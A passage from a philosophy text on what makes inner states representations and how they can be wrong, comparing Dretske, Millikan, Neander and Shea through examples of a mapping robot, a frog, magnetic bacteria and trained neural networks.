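It would be a mistake to require that a system be able to detect errors in every state that represents something. Suppose the mapper changes an entry to "blocked" whenever its bumper touches something in a "free" cell. It will then detect a false "free" as soon as it drives there. It may never detect a false "blocked", because it avoids that cell, although its laser might happen to pass over it again. It would be strange to conclude that "free" entries represent the floor and "blocked" entries in the same grid don't. Bickhard could instead require only that the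 system be able to detect some errors in states of that general kind. The mapper meets this weaker requirement, but so would a system that never detected most of its mistakes.

*Error detection is not necessary for representation*, an article in *Mind & Language*, argues that the condition is unmotivated and too strong. It appeals to states that scientists propose in order to explain visual illusions. In one illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point inwards on one line and outwards on the other, and one line looks longer. It still looks longer after we measure both. We have detected the error, but whatever makes the line look longer has not corrected it. Bickhard might say that the relevant system is the whole person together with the ruler. That would answer this case, but not the case of an animal that has the same illusion and cannot measure anything.

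It is better to treat error detection as evidence. In a reply to a different criticism, Shea separates how we can tell that a system has representations from what makes it have them. If a system corrects a state, that is a good reason to think the state can be wrong. If it never does, it may be stuck with its errors.

Corrections can also help us choose between possible contents. When the mapper hits the glass table and changes the entry to "blocked", the laser has correctly registered no echo. The change makes sense if the entry is about solid objects, and very little sense if it is about echoes. A critic could still say that "blocked" means *reflects a laser or trips the bumper*, but then it is hard to see why a bumper hit should override the laser reading. This evidence has limits because, as Bickhard says, a failed action shows only that at least one of its presuppositions was false.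 The mapper's estimate of its own position might have been off, in which case it has corrected the wrong cell.

### Success, failure and a map of Toronto

Shea holds that correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds and misrepresentation explains why it fails. What counts as success depends on the system's tasks, and the next step covers where those come from. Success in this sense can be good or bad, so someone who catches a falling child and someone who stabs a person in the heart have both succeeded. Shea also accepts that some failures have nothing to do with false content. If a patient with a brain lesion fails at something, the physical damage may be the whole explanation.

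His view gives us another reason to prefer the present-tense reading of the mapper's grid. Suppose whoever moved the chair left it in a hallway cell marked "free", and the mapper drives into it. If the entry means the cell is clear now, the entry is false, and that error explains why the mapper crashed and where. If it means the cell was clear at the last scan, the entry is true, and we have to look elsewhere for the mistake.

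Bielecka and Miłkowski turn this kind of explanation into an argument that rational agents must have representations. Alice is waiting for the 9:05 bus, unaware that the company cancelled the service the day before. A rational agent who represents her situation well enough chooses means that are likely to work, and waiting for this bus won't work. Alice is rational, so she does not represent her situation well enough. They make the same argument about a dog that digs for a bone after its owner has taken it away.

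The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than it looks, because an agent with no representations at all would also fail to represent its situation well enough. But Alice went to that particular stop at five past nine, as she would have done if the bus were running, which suggests that she represents something false. The argument also assumes that the agent is rational. That is reasonable for Alice and plausible for the dog, but we can't take it for granted with a vacuum cleaner.

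Yetman rejects the link between representation and success. With the same map of Toronto, he will reliably reach his destination if he lines up its compass rose with north, and just as reliably get lost if he lines it up the opposite way. He also imagines a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with this map as with a perfect one. Yetman infers that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, and therefore that the possibility of error should not be a criterion for representing.

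Yetman's examples show that we can't infer that a map is accurate from the success of the person using it. Someone can misuse an accurate map and fail, or succeed with a bad map because it is right about the roads they take. But Shea can agree that a representation explains success only in combination with how the system uses it. The examples also assume that the map could be wrong. When Yetman says that the highways are correct and the side streets are not, he relies on a standard that the map might or might not meet, and such a standard is all that the possibility of error requires.

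Yetman also argues that knowledge is a representational state that cannot misrepresent, since nobody can know something false. But we call a state "knowledge" partly because it is correct. Someone who knows that it is raining is in a state that could have been a false belief if the rain had stopped.

The upside-down map example also works better for printed maps than for brain states. We can hold a printed map's content fixed while we vary its use because its makers decided what the symbols mean, but nobody has done this for the states in an animal's brain. If a rat always turned left when its food was on the right, we could say that it had an accurate map and read it backwards, or that it had a reversed map and read it normally. Both descriptions explain every wrong turn, so until something else determines what the map represents, we can't say that the rat keeps failing despite having an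 accurate map.

### States that are always wrong

So far the errors have been occasional. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers states that are wrong nearly all the time. Some philosophers think that nothing really has a colour of the sort that we seem to see. If they are right, a tomato looks red today, will look red tomorrow, and has never been red. Mendelovici says that a type of state *reliably misrepresents* a property if three conditions hold:

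1. States of that type represent objects as having the property.
2. Most or all of those objects do not have it.
3. The states make the same mistake, or would make it, in the same kind of circumstances on different occasions.

She compares this with a test that is reliable but not valid. An admissions exam might give a student nearly the same score every time without measuring aptitude. It would presumably measure something else, perhaps hours of preparation or parents' income. Similarly, when a state reliably misrepresents, it responds to one property and represents another.

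This difficulty is different from the disjunction problem, which a theory can solve only if it allows a horse state to be wrong occasionally. Most theories do this by picking out favoured circumstances that fix the state's content, and counting the state as wrong when it occurs in others. But then the state cannot be wrong in the favoured circumstances. On one theory, a state represents whatever it responds to when it helps its owner survive or flourish. Mendelovici replies that a constant error can be helpful. If your car always looks red to you, you can find it in a car park by looking for red, even if nothing is red. The theory implies that the state is either correct after all or never helpful.

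Mendelovici claims in this paper only that a theory of representation should not rule out in advance that colour experience is like this, not that it is. A defender of these theories can reply that an experience of red represents whatever surface property makes things look red, so the tomato is red after all. The strength of this reply depends on whether we have some idea of what the experience represents, apart from what it responds to. We seem to have one for colours, because we know how they look, but we usually don't for a cell in a rat's brain or an entry in a robot's memory.

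Suppose a factory fault makes every distance in the mapper's memory 5% too long. The mapper still gets home, because it measures, plans and drives with the same stretched distances. We could say it is wrong about every distance in the flat, or that it is right about all of them in a private unit of about 95 centimetres. Its driving fits both descriptions equally well. But if the mapper also sent the owner the floor area in square metres, the figure would be about 10% too high, and the error would affect something outside the mapper's own measuring and driving.

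In *More about Error*, Cummins describes a related kind of error, which is *forced* because the system has no way to express the truth. If "blocked" means that no part of a square is passable and "free" means that all of it is, the mapper's grid cannot show a diagonal wall correctly. When the wall cuts a square in half, either entry is wrong about half the square. A better laser would not help, although a finer grid would make the errors smaller.

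### Looking for an error

We should describe the error before looking for it, because once we have seen what happens, we can always find a content that fits. For the mapper, we might predict that after someone moves a chair, the entry for its old place will stay "blocked" and the machine will go round the empty spot. We should also write down the most plausible content that would make the entry correct, such as *blocked at the last scan*, and look for a case where the two contents lead us to expect different behaviour or a different correction.

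Not every breakdown counts as a false representation. If a loose wire wipes the grid, the mapper has no entries left that could be wrong. A state may also be wrong without causing a failure, as when the mapper goes round the place where the chair used to be and reaches its dock a few seconds late. In an artificial network, a researcher can deliberately induce an error and then try to correct it.

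The beam-follower is a harder case. Suppose a mirror in the hallway reflects the dock's infrared beam, and the left receiver gets the stronger signal even though the dock is on the right. The machine drives to the mirror, bumps into it, backs off, turns at random and tries again. Its state was false if the difference between its voltages means *the dock is to the left*, but true if the difference means *the signal is stronger on the left*. The bump does not help us choose between these readings, because the machine still compares the voltages in the same way and will follow the reflection again whenever it detects it. The natural reason for calling the state wrong is that the receivers are there to get the machine to its dock.

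## Find what sets the standard of correctness

When we say that the beam-follower's receivers are there to get it to its dock, we give them a *function*, something they are supposed to do. A function can set a standard of correctness because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man's pineal gland has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin even if damage stops it from secreting any. "Supposed to" here marks the distinction biologists routinely make between working and failing, and has no moral meaning.

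Philosophers call theories that explain content by function *teleosemantics*. Most of these theories define a thing's function by its history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and so helps explain why we have hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and thumping is a side effect. On a rival view, which Cummins defended, a part's function is whatever it now contributes to the activity of the whole, regardless of its history. This makes failure hard to describe, because a gland that secretes nothing contributes nothing, and so has no function to fail at. Some philosophers reply that a malfunction is just a statistically unusual way of working, but then a disease would stop being a malfunction once nearly everyone had it.

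Dretske, Millikan, Shea and the philosopher Karen Neander each connect content to function differently. Two examples show the differences. One is a frog that catches flies by flicking its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The other is Dretske's bacterium, whose tiny magnets turn it towards magnetic north and so down into water with less oxygen.

### Dretske: a job acquired by learning

Dretske starts with *indicators*, states that vary reliably with some condition. An indicator becomes a representation when it acquires the function of indicating that condition, which can happen through learning. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, illustrates this with his cat, Zoey. A state inside Zoey occurred whenever someone poured food into her dish. As a kitten, she found food whenever she went to the dish after hearing that sound, and because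 the state indicated the sound, this reward led the state to make her run to the dish. If the sound of pouring marbles triggers the state, the state is wrong, because marbles played no part in how it acquired its function.

The bacterium has learned nothing, and Dretske found it harder to deal with. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead the bacterium up to the surface, where the oxygen kills it. This looks like the kind of mistake Dretske was looking for, one that occurs in nature without anyone's interpretation. But we can describe the magnets' function as indicating water with little oxygen, in which case their signal is wrong, or as indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case it is right. So although Ramsey attacks the claim that the magnets represent where the safe water is, Dretske himself concluded that this was not a clear case of error.

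Adding a second sense does not help. Suppose the bacterium could also detect light, which is brighter near the surface. We could then say its state indicates *magnetic north or dimmer light*, and the disjunction problem returns. Dretske's solution was to require that the system be able to keep learning new signs of the same thing. The signs then change over time but what they indicate stays the same, so the state's function has to concern that thing.

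Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, when the list of signs is complete and we could treat the whole list as the content. A more serious worry is that some perception is innate, and Dretske's requirement would seem to deny it any determinate content. He later appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement, keeping it only for content that explains behaviour. (His account of that explanation comes under a later step.)

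### Millikan: what the user needs

Millikan treats every representation as a message from a *producer*, which makes it, to a *consumer*, which acts on it. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The first beaver is the producer and the others are the consumers. Inside a frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that controls the tongue is the consumer.

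To find what a state represents, we first ask what its consumer is for. The frog's tongue mechanism exists because it fed the frog's ancestors. We then ask what had to be true, when it fed them, for the state to lead to a meal in the usual way. There had to be food where the frog snapped. The state therefore represents that there is frog food at that place now, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. By the same reasoning, the bacterium's magnets represent the direction of less oxygen, because its swimming mechanism keeps it alive only if it swims that way, whether or not that way is also north.

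On this account, a message can be unreliable and still have a meaning. A beaver's tail slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, as long as diving saved enough beavers when the danger was real. Dretske's strict notion of indication, by contrast, requires that the condition be present every time the state occurs, at least while the state is acquiring its function.

One difficulty is that a meal did the frog no good if the fly carried a disease or a crow stood nearby. If the content includes everything necessary for success, the frog's state means something like *healthy food with no crow about*. Millikan replies that the visual system could not have the function of producing states with such specific content, because nothing that reaches the frog's eyes carries information about infection. This reply may not be enough, because if most flies were healthy, a dark speck carried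 some information about healthy food, just as it carried some information about food.

Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with a story about the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. Every morning they climb a hill to see something red, and the mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way. But the kimu would hurry towards a red flag planted among the snorf, and they may never have seen a snorf. Millikan accepts the result and argues that the property a state represents need not be the property that causes it, since otherwise nothing could represent food as nourishing.

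### Neander: what the producer responds to

Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. A visual system has the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, and each state represents what the system is supposed to respond to in that way. Evolution can favour only a sensitivity that some ancestors had. No frog's eyes have ever been sensitive to nutrition, so the frog's visual system cannot have the function of responding to it. The state represents that something small, dark and moving is there, so a frog that snaps at a moving pellet is right about what it sees. For the same reason, the kimu's state represents *red*.

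On this view the frog can still make mistakes, though fewer. A frog with brain damage in the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Its internal state is then wrong, because neither is the kind of thing that is supposed to cause that state.

The frog's visual system also responds to light on its retina, so Neander needs a reason to leave the light out of the content. Her reason is that evolution favoured responding to the light because it was a means of responding to the speck, and not the other way round.

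Neander intended the theory for perception, and it is debatable whether a bacterium perceives anything. If we apply it anyway, the bacterium's magnets respond to magnetism, not to oxygen. Responding to the local field was presumably a way of responding to the Earth's field, so the content would be that magnetic north is this way. A bar magnet then causes an error about the direction of magnetic north after all.

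### Shea: what the system achieves

Shea begins with what the whole system achieves. A *task function* is an outcome that meets two conditions:

1. The system produces it *robustly*, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
2. Some process has *stabilised* it. The process might be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's having helped this individual to survive.

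A state represents a condition if the correlation between them directly helps explain how the system performs its task. The frog's state correlates with both dark specks and food. If the task is getting fed, the correlation with specks explains success only because specks are often food. The correlation with food explains success directly, so by this rule the state is presumably about food.

Robustness rules out some simple cases. If a plant closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, the closing is not a robust outcome, but it just about qualifies if changes in light also trigger it. A gun responds only to its trigger, so the firing pin, which was a problem for Yetman's conditions, apparently fails the test. The bacterium seems to fail too, because magnetism is its only guide to safe water, but it would pass with the added light sensor.

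But it isn't always clear how to count inputs. We could say that the bacterium responds to one input, magnetism, or to as many inputs as there are directions a magnetic field can point. Whether a state has content shouldn't depend on how we count, so it is better to treat robustness as a matter of degree, as Shea does once a system meets his minimum.

### The frog and the bacterium compared

The table gives the content each theory assigns if we keep Dretske's learning requirement and assume that the frog's snapping is innate.

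| Theory | Frog's state | Wrong about a moving pellet? | Bacterium's magnets | Wrong near a bar magnet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | No determinate content | No clear error | No determinate content | No clear error |
| Millikan | There is frog food | Yes | Less oxygen this way | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No | Magnetic north this way | Yes, about north |
| Shea | There is food | Yes | Probably no content | No |

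The theories disagree even though they start from the same facts about anatomy and evolution. Fodor argued from cases like this that function cannot settle content. If flies and dark specks always went together in the frog's habitat, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other, so we can describe the function either way.

The usual reply is that evolution can distinguish properties that always occur together, as with pumping and thumping, because only one contributed to survival. But in the frog's case both contributed, because the frog got fed by detecting specks. Neander gives the example of an antelope gene that changes the shape of haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood. The new shape increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelope reach higher ground, where it finds better grass, becomes healthier and has more offspring. Evolution favoured the gene for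 all these effects, so we can't find a single function just by asking what it favoured.

Many philosophers doubt that anyone has explained what sets the standard of correctness. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of more than a dozen proposals is convincing, then offers its own. Papic's *The Persistence of Indeterminacy* (2025) examines teleosemantics and two other kinds of theory, and concludes that none isolates what gives a representation its content.

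We can still make progress with a particular claim by asking what it has to explain. Neander points out that scientists who study vision want to know how the frog's brain sorts what it sees, and for them *small, dark and moving* is the right kind of content. It explains why the frog ignores a motionless dead fly. To explain why a laboratory frog has a stomach full of pellets, it helps more to say that its state misrepresented the pellets as food. Fodor would object that the content now depends on our interests. That is partly true, but we stated the behaviour to be explained before we knew which cases would count as errors, so we can't switch contents whenever one of them gives an awkward result.

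### A duplicate with no history

All four theories make content depend on the past, at least for living things. In 1987 Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance and forming an exact duplicate of him, known as Swampman. Swampman talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends cannot tell them apart. But evolution did not shape Swampman, and he has never learned anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, theories that take functions from history imply that his parts have no functions and his brain states have no content, even when he talks about philosophy.

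Most people find this hard to believe. On any theory, some of Swampman's supposed thoughts would be mistaken, because he can't remember a life he didn't have, and the wife he thinks of as his isn't. But it is much stranger to deny that he sees the wall in front of him.

Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a duplicate of his old Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" does not move with the fuel. He argued that the gauge can't be broken, though we want to say it is, because it never acquired the function of measuring fuel. That seems right about the car, but it doesn't settle the case of Swampman. If conscious experience depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman has experiences of red, and it then presumably seems to him that something is red, which looks like a state with content. Dretske avoided the problem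 by denying that experience depends only on the brain, which is a large claim to accept for the sake of a theory of content.

Millikan and Neander argue that intuitions about Swampman are irrelevant. A liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition is not water, even if people call it that. Similarly, states that look like thoughts might lack the history that makes something a thought. This is a fair defence if content does consist in history, but we need other evidence for that, such as the theory's success with real animals.

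On Shea's theory, Swampman would have no content at first but might acquire some before long. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which discusses Swampman because the case bears on artificial systems, cites Shea for the view that a system with no history can acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and settles into patterns of success and failure. A critic can still object that Swampman's first reach for a glass succeeds for the same reasons as his fiftieth.

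A copied computer program has its structure because the original had it, so, unlike Swampman, it inherits the history that gave the structure its function. A network would be comparable to Swampman if someone set its connections at random and they happened to match a trained network's exactly.

### Functions that people supply

The mapper's history is mostly one of engineers deciding what to build, so a critic could say its content is borrowed from the engineers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of original content cannot rest on functions that themselves depend on someone's intentions.

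Dretske's recipe analogy, from his essay "If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works", expresses the same restriction. His son once assembled a television from a kit and learned almost nothing about how televisions work, because he did not understand the parts. According to the course page from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, Dretske thought suitable parts for a thinker were easy to find, since even a compass from a hardware shop would do.

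A compass gets its job from the walker who uses it. On Dretske's account, a machine with meanings of its own would need internal indicators and a process, such as learning from the results of its behaviour, that gives some of them control over what it does because of what they indicate. We could build such a machine and even arrange its training, but we couldn't determine what its states mean just by declaring it.

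Shea is more permissive and allows design to supply a task function. This seems reasonable for explaining what a machine does. The engineers' purpose explains why the mapper has a grid and what counts as a failure, and the grid would keep guiding the machine even if the engineers forgot about it. The fuel gauge, by contrast, needs people to use its reading as well as to set its standard.

Purposes are harder to apply to a machine whose parts nobody designed. Engineers who train a neural network usually do not know what its internal states do, so Hurshman concludes that such components cannot get functions from the engineers' intentions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) replies with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans could not have known about the plates,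 but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, so the paper says that the minerals have the function of forming plates. Similarly, a component of a network has what the paper calls a *deployment function* if it contributes to what people design, deploy or use the system to do.

This proposal suits engineers, who usually want to know why a system fails at its present job, not how it was trained. But it makes a state's content depend on who is using the system and for what. Suppose an estate agent uses the mapper's grid to draw floor plans. An entry of "blocked" where a chair stands is correct for getting home, but it is an error in the floor plan because it puts a wall in the middle of the kitchen, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. If we adopt deployment functions, we have to say which use we mean, and we shouldn't claim that the machine represents that content independently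 of its users.

### Training as a history

Training might give a network functions that depend less directly on its users. The trainers choose a *loss function*, a formula that scores how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The training program gives the network an example, calculates the loss, and slightly changes the strength of each connection in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this for many examples.

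Suppose that, early in training, one pattern of activation occurs slightly more often when a picture contains a cat. If later parts of the network give better answers by relying on that pattern, training strengthens the connections that produce and use it. By the end, the pattern controls the output because it carried information about cats. This is close to what happened to Zoey. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that training is a form of artificial selection, and that the function of a configuration of connections depends on its role in reducing the loss.

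The comparison between training and evolution is imperfect, because natural selection works on a population whose members leave different numbers of offspring, whereas training usually changes one network. But Justin Garson has argued that keeping some things and discarding others can count as selection even without reproduction, and Dretske's account requires only learning.

People also choose the loss function, so a critic can say that the standard of correctness still depends on those people's purposes. Pointing out that the training program runs automatically would not be enough to answer this objection.

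A better reply is that the trainers' purposes only set up the rewards. Zoey's owner may have wanted her to come running, but she learned to do it because she was fed, and her state would have acquired the same function even if he had had no plans for her. Likewise, a state inside the network can acquire a function without the trainers having any opinion about it.

Food is good for a cat whatever its owner wants, but a low loss is good for a network only because somebody decided to aim for it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly objects that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that had to feed and flee, and is less convincing for systems selected for adequate language. Training by a loss function supplies a standard of correctness if the standard only has to explain why the state is there and what it does, which is all Dretske's account of recruitment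 strictly requires, but not if the standard has to matter to the system itself. So training looks like the right kind of history for a standard of correctness, but it leaves open whether the content is original in every sense that philosophers have wanted.

Training also leaves by-products that, like the thumping of the heart, have no function. A network starts with random connections, and some patterns may survive only because they did no harm. Finding a pattern in a trained network is therefore not enough to show that it has a function. We also need evidence that the information it carries helped to reduce the loss.

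It may be impossible to say exactly when such a pattern acquires its content. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains the content of states in a system that already uses them, and so cannot explain how the first such system arises. A network starts with random connections and no part that uses the cat pattern properly, and presumably develops one by degrees during training. The lack of an exact starting point matters to a theory of how representation originates, but it is not a reason to doubt the conclusion about the trained network.

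### Several stages, several standards

A single network often goes through several kinds of training. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* describes BERT, a language network that was first trained to fill in missing words and to predict whether one sentence follows another. Researchers can then train it further to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because one of its states marks "waltzes" as a verb. That state is wrong by the standard set by either stage of training, because treating "waltzes" as a verb would be a mistake in both.

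The stages of learning can also set conflicting standards. Suppose a robot cleaner has a camera and a network that learns in two stages. In the first, it learns to predict which parts of a photograph people have labelled "furniture". In the second, it drives around and receives a penalty whenever it bumps into something or makes a needless detour. Afterwards, one of the network's states occurs when the cleaner faces a table whose cloth hangs to the floor, although the cleaner could drive under the cloth. The state is correct if it means *furniture* but wrong if it means *something in the way*.

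Biologists face the same problem with organs that have changed their use. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs once selected for flight, but nobody thinks the flippers are malfunctioning because penguins can't fly. Some philosophers therefore base a trait's function on recent selection, including selection that only preserves the trait by removing harmful mutations. On this view, the second stage now sets the standard for the cleaner's state if the penalties changed the state or its effects, or would have done so had the state caused enough trouble. If the second stage never affected that part of the network, for instance because the engineers had frozen its connections, the state keeps the function it got from the labels.

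This rule will not settle every case. The second stage might preserve a state for a mixture of reasons, or act on it too weakly to matter. We should then report two candidate contents and say which stage supports each. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a state may represent what it correlates with under training conditions, but when there are several stages, we still have to say which conditions count.

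A language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its input without any change to its connections, and Harding thinks it is unclear whether this stabilises anything in Shea's sense. She avoids this difficulty by stipulating the task and asking what a state represents relative to it. That is a sensible way to run an experiment, as long as people remember that the standard was stipulated. The choice of standard matters a great deal for chatbots, because *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* holds that later training directs their states towards human beliefs, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that this training can connect those states to the world.

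### The mapper's standard

Engineers designed the mapper's grid rather than training it, so its design function sets its standard of correctness. That function is to let the planning program get the machine home without collisions. Following Millikan, we judge an entry by what must be true for the program to do this, which for a cell marked "free" is that the machine can drive through it. The laser missed the glass table, so the entry marking that spot "free" was wrong.

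Following Neander, we look at what produces the entries. If the laser were the only producer, "blocked" might mean *something here reflects a laser*, and there would be no error. But the bumper also writes to the grid, and it responds to glass as well as to wood. Echoes and bumps are both ways of detecting solid objects, so this approach also suggests that the entries are about solid objects. The two theories that conflicted over the frog therefore give the same answer for the mapper, at least in the case of the table.

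The beam-follower's own workings give less support to the claim that it made a mistake about the dock, because its receivers respond only to infrared. On Neander's approach, its state could mean that there is a stronger signal on the left, which was true even when the signal came from the mirror. The claim therefore depends almost entirely on what the designers wanted.

Suppose the manufacturer sells a version of the mapper with no ready-made grid, only a small network with random connections between the laser and the wheels, and a rule that weakens whatever connections were active just before a bump. After a week of collisions, one internal state reliably makes the machine swerve, and it does so because it occurred near obstacles. Nobody chose that state or knows which one it is. On Dretske's account, it has acquired the function of indicating obstacles, much as Zoey's state acquired its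 function. A strict critic can still call this content borrowed because the engineers chose to punish bumps, but they did not decide what the state would indicate. If the state occurs in front of a sunbeam, the machine's own history gives us a reason to call it wrong.

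## Check whether the state guides action when the surroundings do not

In the first chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if someone covers its poles with a card, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo heads for Juliet just as directly, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another route. The filings' path is fixed, whether or not it ends at the magnet, while Romeo can vary his path to reach the same end. James thought that pursuing an end and choosing the means to reach it was the mark of a mind.

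The comparison shows why explaining behaviour one movement at a time can be hopeless. Climbing a wall and walking round it have little in common except that both bring Romeo to Juliet. But the comparison doesn't explain what keeps the goal fixed. James also described a frog trapped under an upturned jar of water. It swims up for air, meets the glass, and explores until it comes down again and escapes under the rim. Frogs without their cerebral hemispheres often managed this too. Such a frog may store nothing about where the rim is, and may just try new directions until nothing blocks it. The beam-follower gets round a sofa in much the same way, by bumping and turning, so it passes James's test without any state that stands for what is behind the sofa.

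To find out whether a state keeps the system directed at the same end, we have to remove the condition the state corresponds to and see whether the state still guides the system. A state is *decoupled* from its condition when it guides behaviour while that condition is absent or cannot be sensed.

### The tigers in India

James later asked how a thought can concern something absent. His example, in an 1895 address that he reprinted in *The Meaning of Truth*, was how people in a lecture room can know the tigers in India. He argued that their thought points to tigers because of what it would lead to, not because the tigers are somehow present to the mind, as he thought most people would say. Someone who has the thought would reject a jaguar offered as a tiger, could say true things about tigers, and might even travel to India and come back with skins. James compared this with a stone in one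 field that fits a hole in another. The stone fits even if nobody ever puts it in the hole, because "fits" only describes what would happen if somebody did.

On this view, an idea doesn't have to resemble its object. Jackman writes in *William James's Naturalistic Account of Concepts and His 'Rejection of Logic'* that a concept is roughly about whatever it allows us to handle. The mapper fits this view because its stored pair of coordinates looks nothing like a dock but guides the machine to one.

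The account works less well for mistakes. If someone has taken the dock away, the coordinates lead to a bare patch of floor, but we would not say they are about that patch. James met this difficulty in 1885, when he imagined picking up another person's umbrella instead of his own. At the time he required an idea to resemble its object as well as affect it, but he later thought he had overemphasized resemblance. Without resemblance, "leading" does not determine which destination is right, so the account still needs a standard of correctness, such as a function. James was right, though, that we should look at what a state does for a creature far from the object.

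### Robots that use the world as a model

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks tested how much a machine could do without internal stand-ins for absent things. At the time, one part of a robot usually built a model of the room and another part used the model to plan. The robots in Brooks's *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) instead consist of many activities that run in parallel, each connected to the world through its own sensing and action. He built the robots in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from touching things, the next made it wander, and another made it explore.

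*Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991) describes how such a robot might reach for a drinks can. The module that moves the hand takes over when the scene stops flowing past the sensors and a streak of red appears, without a central program to activate it. Kirsh sums up the idea as exchanging representation for control, since a creature that looks in the right place at the right time may not need a model.

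Brooks advised using the world as its own best model. This works well when the relevant part of the world is in view, because a robot that looks again has current information, whereas a robot relying on a stored map will go around a chair that is no longer there.

Brooks rejected the traditional schemes of artificial intelligence and explicit representations of goals, but he accepted "representations which are partial models of the world". Many readers thought he rejected inner representations altogether. He called that criticism invalid in a passage quoted by *Intelligence without Representation*, a later historical review with the same title as his paper.

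Maja Matarić, who worked in Brooks's laboratory, built a robot called Toto with a model of this kind. Toto followed walls by sonar and compass and recognised a few types of landmark, such as a corridor or a wall on its left. For each new landmark, it set up a small program that recorded the type and compass direction, and linked that program to those for the neighbouring landmarks. When someone sent Toto to a landmark, that landmark's program passed a signal along the links. The program for Toto's current location then turned the robot towards the neighbour on the shortest route.

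Toto's design followed Brooks's style, with no central map or separate planner. But a state stored on an earlier visit allowed a corridor at the other end of the building to affect which way Toto turned. The beam-follower has no comparable state. So we cannot tell whether a machine represents absent things from its general style of engineering, or from what its designer says about representation.

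### How far the present situation can take a creature

According to Kirsh, Brooks held that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh grants that the immediate situation can control a surprising amount. In a jigsaw puzzle, whether a piece fits depends only on the piece and the gap. A correct move never spoils a later one, so the player does not have to look ahead. Making tea for guests does require looking ahead, because the host has to put out enough cups for everyone and stack the tray so that it stays stable on the walk to the parlour.

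Kirsh lists tasks in which the present situation does not determine what to do. They include predicting what other agents will do, preparing for dangers not yet in sight, following advice given from another point of view, rearranging a refrigerator to fit in a new pot, and creative activities such as music. He concludes that people need concepts for these tasks. He uses "concept" to mean, roughly, the ability to recognise a property that different things share and to consider it in new combinations.

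That is a much stronger conclusion than we need here. The mapper can use a grid and some coordinates to drive to a dock it cannot detect, and nobody would say it has the concept of a dock. Kirsh allows that simple circuits with internal states can carry information about a simple future. His examples show that present surroundings are often not enough to guide action, but they don't show that a system must have concepts to make up for this.

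One of his examples does show something about what a stand-in must be like. A robot that reaches a dead end must retrace its steps, and on the way back it sees every object from the other side, so pictures stored on the way out will not match. The robot could leave marks on the floor, but otherwise it has to store the layout in a form that doesn't depend on where it was looking from, such as the mapper's grid.

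### Representation-hungry tasks

The philosopher John Haugeland turned the idea of a stand-in into a definition in 1991. In the version given by Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, a system is representational if it meets three conditions:

1. It coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present.
2. It does so by having something that stands in for the absent thing.
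3. The stand-in belongs to a general representational scheme.

Facchin objects that the third condition is circular because it uses the word it is supposed to explain. We can avoid the word by requiring the system to be able to form many such stand-ins in a regular way. The mapper can do this because any pair of numbers corresponds to a spot on the floor.

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio used Haugeland's definition in 1994 to answer Brooks and other critics of representation. They accepted that the critics' robots worked without representations, but argued that the robots had faced only easy problems, in which something in the surroundings could guide each step. Harder problems are *representation-hungry*, meaning that they concern something absent or abstract. Tomorrow morning's coffee is absent, because it cannot send anyone a signal today. The Pope's belongings are abstract in Clark and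 Toribio's special sense, because his ring and robes send signals but share no look that marks them as his.

Clark and Toribio's best example concerns macaques. A high-ranking female's support often decides a fight, and she tends to support monkeys who groom her. Other monkeys avoid fighting an individual they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming has ended. It is hard to see how they could do this unless something inside them had kept a record. As Facchin reads them, Clark and Toribio argued only that critics had not yet supplied another explanation, and so had no right to reject representations in general.

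Whether a state guides action when its object is absent is a better test of representation than whether it responds to something abstract. Ramsey, whom Facchin cites, points out that the firing rate of a car's spark plugs depends on the positions of the pedals and on the cruise control. Those inputs have no more in common physically than the Pope's ring and robes, but we can explain the car's response to them without a representation.

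### What the surroundings still supply

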